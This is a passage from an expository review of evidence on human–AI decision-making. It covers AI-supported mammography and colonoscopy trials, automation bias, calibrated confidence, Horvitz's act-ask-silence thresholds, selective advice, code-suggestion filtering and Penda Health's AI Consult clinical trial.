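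*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | Usual reading by two radiologists | Reading with AI |
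|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings, found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms (772 compared with 765). After the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the reduction in readings had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work. They assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour and did not time the readings.

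The cancers diagnosed between screening rounds are the best test of whether a reassuring score led radiologists to miss tumours. If it had often done so, more of these cancers should have appeared in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the lower workload, so the result was within their limit.

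The workflow differed from the experiments with wrong advice. Radiologists first read each image without the software's marks and turned the marks on at the end. The software marked only about the riskiest 30% of examinations, which limited how many false marks radiologists had to consider. A radiologist made the final decision in every case and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

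However, radiologists saw the overall risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to make use of the bias this would introduce. They expected people to search harder when they knew that cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that it was rare. The results from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how well the score separated the two situations:

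| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader's time therefore went to the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. Within that group, the software separately flagged the riskiest 1% of all examinations, and the instructions were to call the women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Of the 189 women called back in this way, 136 had cancer.

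A good score also limits the harm from relying on it. If readers relaxed on examinations scored 1–7, they could miss only the few cancers in that group. But in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the software had missed more than a third of the cancers. The trial and the experiment are compatible because a radiologist using software can get worse at finding the cancers it misses and still find more cancers overall.

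The trial did not test whether hiding the marks at first, using a second reader selectively or the quality of the software contributed most to its success. It also compared two ways of organising screening, so it does not show how much the software helped an individual radiologist. A Korean study comes closer to measuring that, because only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in the number of women they called back.

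Nearly all the Swedish radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they worked at one centre with one type of scanner and one version of the software. Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Clauser points out that an update to the scanner or the software could also make the AI less accurate without anyone noticing. Radiologists who had learned to trust the old version would be slow to catch the new errors.

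### Do explanations help?

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed the model's bad reasoning did not help clinicians reject its wrong advice or reverse the fall in their accuracy. Some clinicians saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

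Explanations can also add little when the advice is good. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas each prediction was based on. The map's extra 0.8 points could be chance. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, perhaps because any explanation makes advice seem better founded.

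An explanation is more useful if people can check it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI assistants. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. A player can compare a clue with the question in seconds. A coloured patch on an X-ray is harder to check because it shows where the model found its evidence but not why the evidence matters.

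Sánchez suggests that this difference may also explain why AI has helped more with finding tumours than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas a doctor given a complete diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning to check it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the break-even formula, in which help is worth more when checking is quick.

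### Judging before seeing the advice

If advice misleads people by shaping their first impression, it could help to have them form their own view before seeing it. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which delaying the advice significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations.

The quiz teams in the study by Gor and colleagues agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI assistants and gave a final answer. With this help, they did better than either the people or the AI alone, and they rarely gave up a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion. The researchers put this error at 1.7%, compared with 3.9% for failing to take up a correct suggestion.

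But committing to an answer can make people defend it. When one of the two assistants agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to take up correct advice more often, in 64.5% of cases. Answering first may therefore make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to ignore good advice. Every team answered first, so the study does not establish how they would have done if they had seen the suggestions from the start.

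Judging first can improve a person's accuracy, but it takes her longer than working without an assistant because she does the whole task alone and then reads the advice. The Swedish trial reduced the workload because most mammograms no longer needed a second radiologist. Other work that uses this method would need a similar change for AI to save time.

Another option is to hide the advice from the radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the absence of an AI flag could not make them search less carefully. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI in this way found about 4% more cancers, and the data rule out any appreciable drop in detection.

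### Showing how confident the AI is

An assistant can also show how likely it is to be right, so that people know when to check. This works only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The quiz assistants were far from calibrated. One stated with 93% confidence that the element midway between boron and fluorine is carbon, when it is nitrogen. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance.

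Calibrating a model's confidence figures may not be enough to help people decide when to follow it. Cao and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether 15 skin marks were cancerous, first alone and then with a model that classified 12 of them correctly. Participants saw either no confidence figure, the model's raw figure, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases. The calibrated percentage was no better than the raw figure at helping people decide when to follow the model. The frequency helped them adjust their reliance on the model and made them less attached to their first answers. The participants were untrained and the images were unfamiliar to them, so experts may respond differently.

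Stating any accuracy figure may also make an assistant seem more trustworthy than it is. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy on a yes-or-no task was 50%, no better than chance.

### When the assistance is withdrawn

People who work with AI for long enough may become less able to do the task without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the video helps doctors find more adenomas. In a trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, the share in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

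Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had begun using it. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the software's marks. But the study compared different patients at different times. If doctors began using the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The study also cannot show whether any loss of skill lasts or happens in other kinds of work.

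Even a real loss of this size would not cancel the benefit if doctors used the software most of the time. Suppose they gain 14.4 points when they use it, as in the trial, and lose six points when they don't. They would then find more adenomas overall as long as they used it for at least 30% of patients. A hospital that used it less often, for example because it had equipped only one of its four rooms, could find fewer than before.

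## The expected-benefit rule for acting, asking or staying silent

In most of the experiments so far, the assistant gave advice on every case and left the user to decide whether to follow it. An assistant can instead estimate whether its help is worth the user's attention, and stay silent when it isn't. This choice matters most for proactive assistants, which offer help or act without being asked.

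In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out a rule for deciding whether a program should act, ask or stay silent. He illustrated it with LookOut, which worked alongside Microsoft Outlook's email and calendar. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

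### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose the user wants help with probability *p*. There are four possible outcomes, each with its own value to her, or utility:

| | She wants help | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | *a* | *b* |
| The assistant stays silent | *c* | *d* |

Acting is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and silence is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action (*a* − *c*) and *C* the cost of an unwanted one (*d* − *b*). Acting is then better than silence when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

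*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

For example, if acting saves the user 10 seconds when she wants help and wastes 4 when she doesn't, the assistant should act when the probability that she wants help is above 4/14, or about 0.29. It should therefore sometimes act even when she probably doesn't want help, because a wanted action saves more time than an unwanted one wastes.

The assistant can also ask. A question saves less time than acting when she wants help, because she has to answer it, but it wastes less when she doesn't. If it saves 8 seconds when she wants help and wastes 1 when she doesn't, asking is better than silence when *p* is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p* − (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 0.60. The assistant should therefore stay silent below 0.11, ask between 0.11 and 0.60, and act above 0.60. At a probability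 of 0.3, acting saves 0.2 seconds on average and asking saves 1.7.

A question is useful only if it takes little time. If a question saved 7 seconds or wasted 3, the assistant should never ask, because either acting or staying silent would be better at every probability.

### What moves the thresholds

| Situation | What changes | Silent below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | – | 0.11 | 0.60 |
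| User concentrating on something else | An unwanted action wastes 12 s, an unwanted question 3 s | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| User in a hurry | Not getting wanted help costs 10 s more | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Action hard to undo | An unwanted action wastes 600 s | 0.11 | 0.997 |

A user's being busy can raise or lower the thresholds. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more harmful when the user is concentrating on something else, and missing help is more harmful when she is in a hurry. An assistant that detects only that she is busy has no basis for choosing which way to adjust.

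LookOut's mistakes were easy to undo, since the user could close the calendar. If the assistant instead emailed someone to accept a meeting, an unwanted message might take her ten minutes to fix, so it should ask first unless it is 99.7% sure. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Interpretive Proactivity*, make a similar point about keyboards, where there is no time to ask. Undoing one autocorrected word is quick, but guessing the wrong language can spoil a whole stretch of text, so a keyboard should wait longer before choosing a language than before correcting a word.

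*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), treats permission for some actions as a fixed requirement, not as another factor to weigh. For example, an assistant needs its user's authorisation to pay a bill, no matter how sure it is that she wants to pay it, and her having accepted similar suggestions before does not count as authorisation.

An assistant can also reduce the harm from wrong guesses by doing less. When LookOut could not work out the time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. If the user ignored a question, the question disappeared by itself. Horvitz did not compare LookOut's users with people working without it, so the paper does not show whether these choices saved time overall.

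### Waiting for a better moment

The basic rule compares acting now with never acting, but an assistant that stays silent can still help later. Suppose the user is concentrating, and an unwanted action now would waste 12 seconds. In a minute she will pause, and an unwanted action would then waste only 4 seconds, though wanted help would save 9 seconds instead of 10. If *p* is 0.7, acting now saves 3.4 seconds on average, asking now saves 4.7, and acting at the pause saves 5.1. The assistant should therefore wait, even though acting now would be better than never acting.

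LookOut used a simple version of this idea. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before they accepted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was longer.

Waiting can also give the assistant more information. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, consider a typist who has entered "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The next letter will show which, so waiting for it can be better than showing a suggestion that is wrong half the time. However, planning ahead made little difference on a keyboard. With 500 common words, it changed the best choice in at most about 2% of situations, and in simulations with real text it did not increase typing speed. Waiting probably matters more for pop-ups, which take more attention than a suggested word.

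### Advice that changes the decision

A calendar assistant is useful if the user wants its service, but advice on a decision is useful only if it improves the decision. If a doctor has already made the right diagnosis, an assistant that is 99% sure of the same diagnosis can add little except reading time. If she has made a mistake, a less confident assistant could help her correct it. Confidence alone is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to speak. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* likewise distinguishes the value of an AI's signal by itself from its value when combined with what the person already knows.

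Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, built a rule around disagreement. The expert first makes her own judgment, and the AI speaks only if the expected improvement is worth the time she would spend reconciling its advice with her view. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Let *q* be the probability that it is the AI, *s* the probability that she accepts its advice, and *k* the cost of the disagreement, measured in errors. Accepting the advice raises her chance of being right from 1 − *q* to *q*, so the AI should speak when

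*s*(2*q* − 1) > *k*

Suppose one error does as much harm as ten disagreements, so *k* is 0.1. If she accepts half of the advice that contradicts her, the AI should speak when it is more than 60% likely to be right. If she accepts a fifth, the threshold rises to 75%. If she accepts only a tenth, the AI has no reason to speak, because even perfect advice would only offset the time it took.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes an earlier method that withheld advice whenever the person was more likely to reject it than accept it. This rule is sometimes too cautious. If a person accepts 40% of the advice that contradicts her, and that advice is right 95% of the time, each piece of it prevents 0.36 errors on average, well above the penalty of 0.1.

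The 2024 paper tested the newer rule on simulated experts making decisions about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. An AI that always gave advice could leave the experts worse off even when it was more accurate than they were, while a selective AI could help even when it was less accurate. In one case, the simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but was highly confident about both. Most patients were men, but 65% of the selective AI's advice that contradicted the doctor was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept the selective AI's advice on women as an ordinary AI's. The ordinary AI made the overall result worse.

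These results depend on how well the simulations represent real experts. The AI also needs a record of each expert's decisions, confidence and responses to advice, which a hospital may not have for a newly hired doctor.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can also make a decision worse by stopping people from gathering information. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and considers a perfect test worth its cost only if her chance of being wrong without it is above 15%. Without advice, she orders the test and is always right. With advice that is right 90% of the time, she skips the test and is wrong in one case out of ten. She judges that the savings on tests outweigh the harm from errors, but the patients she misdiagnoses are worse off.

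### A test of learning when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice by asking 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant made 50 forecasts. After each one, an algorithm could show its own estimate, which the participant was free to ignore.

Noti and Chen used 6,250 forecasts from an earlier experiment to train a policy for deciding when to show people an algorithm's estimate. The policy used the case, the estimate and the person's forecast to predict whether the estimate would be closer to the truth than the forecast. In the new experiment, it showed the estimate in 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to show it 74% of the time.

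The linear score in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. The quadratic score squares each distance before averaging, so large mistakes count more heavily.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | How often they adopted it when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
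| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was more accurate than theirs | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Constant advice did not leave people worse off, but selective advice helped them more. Compared with no advice, selective advice improved the quadratic score by about a fifth more than constant advice did, and the linear score by more than three times as much. The last row is an upper limit that no real assistant could reach, because it requires knowing how each case turned out.

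People with selective advice also relied more on their own judgment. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People with selective advice forecast zero 11% of the time, about as often as people with no advice, and these forecasts were more accurate than their average forecast.

Selective advice had mixed results. If a forecast above 30% counts as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. Which is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other. The participants were not judges. They all made their own forecasts before seeing any advice, so selective advice could save them only the time spent reading it.

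### Training an AI for the team's result

A developer can also train the AI to do best on the cases where people will rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* with a simple model of a user. A right decision earns her 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. She can accept the AI's answer with no deduction, or lose half a point to solve the problem herself, which she always does correctly. Working alone therefore earns her 0.5 points. She accepts an answer with an 80% chance of being right, because it earns 0.6 points on average, and solves the problem herself when the AI's confidence is below 75%.

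Under these assumptions, the AI's accuracy on low-confidence cases doesn't matter, because the user ignores its answers in those cases. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected points of the person and AI together, even if this made the AI less accurate. On data about hospital deaths, the AI's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while expected points rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

But actual points, calculated from whether each final decision was right, fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, expected points rose in ten, while actual points rose in only three, all of which used artificial data. On loan data, one retrained model was always uncertain and left every decision to the user, who earned 0.5 points. She would have earned 0.575 with the original model.

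Part of the mismatch probably comes from the formula for expected points, which uses the probability that the model gave to the right answer, not whether its answer was right. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence scores 0.36, although a user who accepted its answers would average 0.6. The model could raise its score to 0.6 by always claiming to be certain. The training therefore rewards overconfidence, and the retrained models did make more high-confidence predictions. The experiments, which involved no human participants, show that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with, but they do not yet offer a reliable way to train a better one.

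### Wrong probabilities and unknown preferences

The expected-benefit rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the assistant in the starting example estimates a 65% chance that the user wants help, when the true chance is 20%. It acts and wastes 1.2 seconds on average, whereas asking would have saved 0.8 seconds.

Poor calibration can make a calculated threshold worse than a crude one. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule much like Horvitz's, but estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether she would accept it. When the estimates of need were uncalibrated, an assistant with a fixed threshold of 0.5 offered help in 92% of the cases that called for it, and 28% of its offers were false alarms. With a threshold calculated from the costs of errors, it offered help in only 39% of those cases, and 40% of its offers were false alarms.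 The calculated threshold was worse on both measures, so no trade-off between misses and false alarms could justify it.

The assistant also needs values for how much the user gains or loses from each outcome. LookOut started with default values, and users could either replace these with their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is probably easier, since few people know how many seconds they lose to an unwanted pop-up. But a user who chooses "ask me less often" may not realise how much useful help she will miss.

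Even a correct probability may not be enough to decide whether to act or ask. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, give the example of a home assistant that estimates a 60% chance that someone wants the blinds closed. The estimate might be based on her closing them on six days out of ten, or on what most other people do because the assistant knows little about her. If her preference varies from day to day, asking what she usually wants would add no information, so the assistant could close the blinds, which she can easily reopen. If it lacks information about her, one question now could improve many later decisions. They also suggest letting users limit the number of questions, but have not tested these ideas in an experiment.

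### The effect on later trust

Horvitz's calculation treats each decision separately, but a false alarm can make people ignore later alarms that are true. A designer can account for this by adding the expected future loss to the immediate loss from an unwanted action. Suppose each unwanted action creates a 1% chance that the user will switch the assistant off and lose 30 minutes of future savings. The expected future loss is 18 seconds, which raises the total loss from 4 seconds to 22. The assistant must then be more than 69% sure that the user wants the action, up from 29%, for acting to be better than staying silent, and it should ask instead of acting unless it is at least 91% sure.

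Some evidence suggests that people respond more to advice when they get less of it. Noti and Chen found that, among people shown the algorithm's estimates at random, those who happened to see fewer adopted a larger share of the ones they saw. They call this a scarcity effect. The correlation was modest (−0.23), and a stronger response helps only if the advice is good. In a study of keyboard suggestions with only nine participants, Chitnis and colleagues found no sign that earlier suggestions affected whether people accepted later ones.

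### When users read silence as approval

The basic rule also assumes that staying silent has no effect on the user. But a user who knows that the assistant warns her about problems may take its silence to mean that everything is fine. Breast screening readers missed more of the cancers that their software left unmarked than they did without the software. Wang and Kuang describe a similar effect in text entry. When a system marks its doubtful guesses, people catch more of the marked mistakes but fewer of the unmarked ones, so the overall gain can be close to zero.

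A user can reasonably put some trust in an assistant's silence. Suppose 10% of reports contain an error, and the assistant flags 80% of those and no others. If it doesn't flag a report, the chance of an error falls to about 2%, so the user can safely check less. Now suppose it withholds half of its warnings when she is busy. The chance of an error in an unflagged report is then about 6%, roughly three times as high. If she doesn't know about the change, she will check too little when she has the least attention to spare.

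When an AI gives advice selectively, an expert may also misread its silence. Wolczynski and colleagues treat withholding advice as equivalent to recommending the expert's own judgment. This is harmless in their calculation because silence leaves her decision unchanged. But a real expert might take silence as confirmation and skip a second look, even though the AI may have withheld its advice only because it predicted she would reject it.

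An assistant can reduce this risk by showing whether it found nothing, was unsure, or did not check the case. It can also keep a withheld suggestion available without interrupting the user. When LookOut was set to act only on request, it could show a red tick on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and the user could point at the icon to see what it proposed. A small mark takes less attention than a pop-up, but users may stop noticing it or treat its absence as approval.

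## How assistants are built to hold back suggestions

Applying Horvitz's rule exactly requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to the user. Developers usually have to build assistants that predict something that can be recorded instead, such as whether a programmer will accept a suggestion or whether a clinician's notes contain a serious mistake. These assistants can interrupt people much less, but that does not always make the work better or faster.

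### Filtering and delaying code suggestions

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built a filter using records of which GitHub Copilot suggestions programmers accepted. The filter uses the code a programmer is working on, her recent behaviour and the suggestion itself to predict how likely she is to accept it, and hides the suggestion if that likelihood is below a threshold. The keyboard that Quinn and Zhai tested used a similar threshold for words. The filter predicts in stages, so it can sometimes rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it, which also saves computing time.

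The researchers tested the filter on past data from 535 programmers. It would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. That is about 18 rejected suggestions hidden for every accepted one. In the earlier study of 21 Copilot users, people spent about three seconds checking each suggestion. At that rate, checking 18 unwanted suggestions takes almost a minute, so the filter saves time unless each wanted suggestion it hides would have saved more than that.

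Nobody used the filter during this test, so the test does not show that programmers would finish sooner with it. Every rejected suggestion also counts as useless in the records, although a programmer may reject some code and still take an idea from it.

Mozannar and colleagues found that trying to maximise how often programmers accept suggestions can make the suggestions worse. Suppose each line of suggested code has an 80% chance of being right, and a programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. She will accept a one-line suggestion 80% of the time and a five-line suggestion 33% of the time. Suppose also that a line takes her 10 seconds to write and 1 second to read. The short suggestion then saves her 7 seconds on average and the long one saves 11, but an assistant trained to maximise acceptance would choose the short one.

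The safest suggestion is something the programmer was about to type anyway, such as a closing bracket. She will nearly always accept it, but it saves her almost no time. The assistant's developers could avoid this problem by training it on an estimate of the time saved, which would count how much accepted code survives later editing and subtract the time spent reading suggestions.

An assistant can also avoid unwanted suggestions by waiting for a pause. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a controller that sets how long a programmer must stop typing before a suggestion appears. Once a minute, a language model uses her activity and code changes to classify her as writing new code or debugging. The delay ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging. Within those limits, it gets shorter if she has accepted many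 suggestions in the past minute and longer if she has accepted few. It changes by at most a tenth of a second at a time.

Nine developers used the assistant in their ordinary work, first with no delay, then with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally with the controller.

| Timing | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Dismissed within 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
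| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the fixed delays. A developer cannot read a suggestion in 0.3 seconds so, judging by the last column, many of the early suggestions probably appeared just as people resumed typing.

The evidence that adapting the delay helps is much weaker. Al Awad and colleagues describe one session with adaptive timing in which a developer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If the table includes that session, the acceptance rate for the rest of the adaptive phase was 15.4%, the same as with fixed delays. Some of the fixed delays were also shorter than the controller's minimum, so waiting longer, rather than adapting the delay, could explain part of the difference. Everyone also went through the three phases in the same order, so developers may just have got used to the assistant.

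The researchers did not measure how long tasks took or how good the code was. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate while giving less help if it withholds useful suggestions along with bad ones. The number of accepted suggestions would show whether this happened, but the phases may have differed in length and in how much people coded, so their totals are not comparable.

### Interrupting clinicians only for serious concerns

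Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda gave them an AI assistant that reviewed a visit when they clicked a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt the assistant, called AI Consult, to check every visit in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version determines when to interrupt.

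Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what she has written so far and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still reject the advice.

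Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In early tests, the software checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Another version ran a new check each time a clinician acknowledged a red alert, even if she was halfway through her next notes, which could set off a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

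Penda also had to adjust how the model assigned colours. The first red alerts were often about gaps in the patient's history, and clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to resolve them. Penda set a more lenient standard for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, which clinicians need before they can choose tests or make a diagnosis. It did this mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of each colour, rather than retraining the model.

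Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors looked for errors in the visit records.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Fewer visits with an error, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

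The difference was larger after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the advice. Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Even 35% is a lot for an assistant that is supposed to interrupt only when necessary.

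The doctors judged errors from the written record, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A trial that measured patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the assistant helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

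Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group but 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the assistant may have helped a little or not at all. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

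The trial confirmed that AI Consult improved the records. An expert panel rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the assistant. But clinicians with the assistant were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, although the comparison included only 315 such patients.

Most of the treatment errors that reviewers count do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks, which helps explain how better records can leave outcomes almost unchanged. The reductions in the earlier study imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI Consult, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Preventing one in eight of these errors may therefore have little effect on the failure rate. It could still matter for patients with long-term conditions, or for a few with something serious. WNYC's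 *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the assistant with helping her detect a baby's heart defect, but the trial was far too small to measure benefits that rare.

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so bad advice does not explain the result. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert can make them look at the advice, but they may still give it too little weight.

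AI Consult added little time to consultations, which had a median length of 11 minutes in both groups. It cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that it had harmed anyone, though they warn that the trial could not rule out rare harms. On this evidence, AI Consult probably did not leave patients worse off, but it helped them less than the reduction in errors would suggest.

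### AI critics that point out faults

Holding back is also a problem for AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Companies train language models partly on human ratings, but raters can miss faults in long or technical answers. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to help raters by pointing out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code.

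The critic also invented bugs. OpenAI could adjust how many problems it reported, but a more thorough critique contained more false and trivial complaints as well as more real ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they filtered out some of its false alarms.

The best setting depends on how long a complaint takes to check and how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose a cautious critic finds five real faults in a set of programs and invents one, while a thorough critic finds seven and invents six. The thorough critic makes seven more complaints but finds only two more faults. If each complaint takes four minutes to check, the reviewer spends an extra 28 minutes, or 14 per additional fault. Finding a security hole is worth 14 minutes, but finding a badly named variable is not. Current models may offer better trade-offs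 than CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4, but a developer still has to choose how much the critic reports.

An assistant can also hold back its conclusion while still giving help. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with people fact-checking AI-written statements. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and relevant evidence. A person who sees only the evidence has to reach her own conclusion, so a wrong verdict cannot sway her directly. The evidence can still mislead her if the assistant selected only passages that support one side.

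The researchers also used the AI's confidence, without showing it to anyone, to decide whether to take the AI's rating of a statement or the person's. The resulting ratings were more accurate than those from either alone. This approach can also save time, because people do not have to check the statements for which the AI's rating is used.

### Scoring speech against silence

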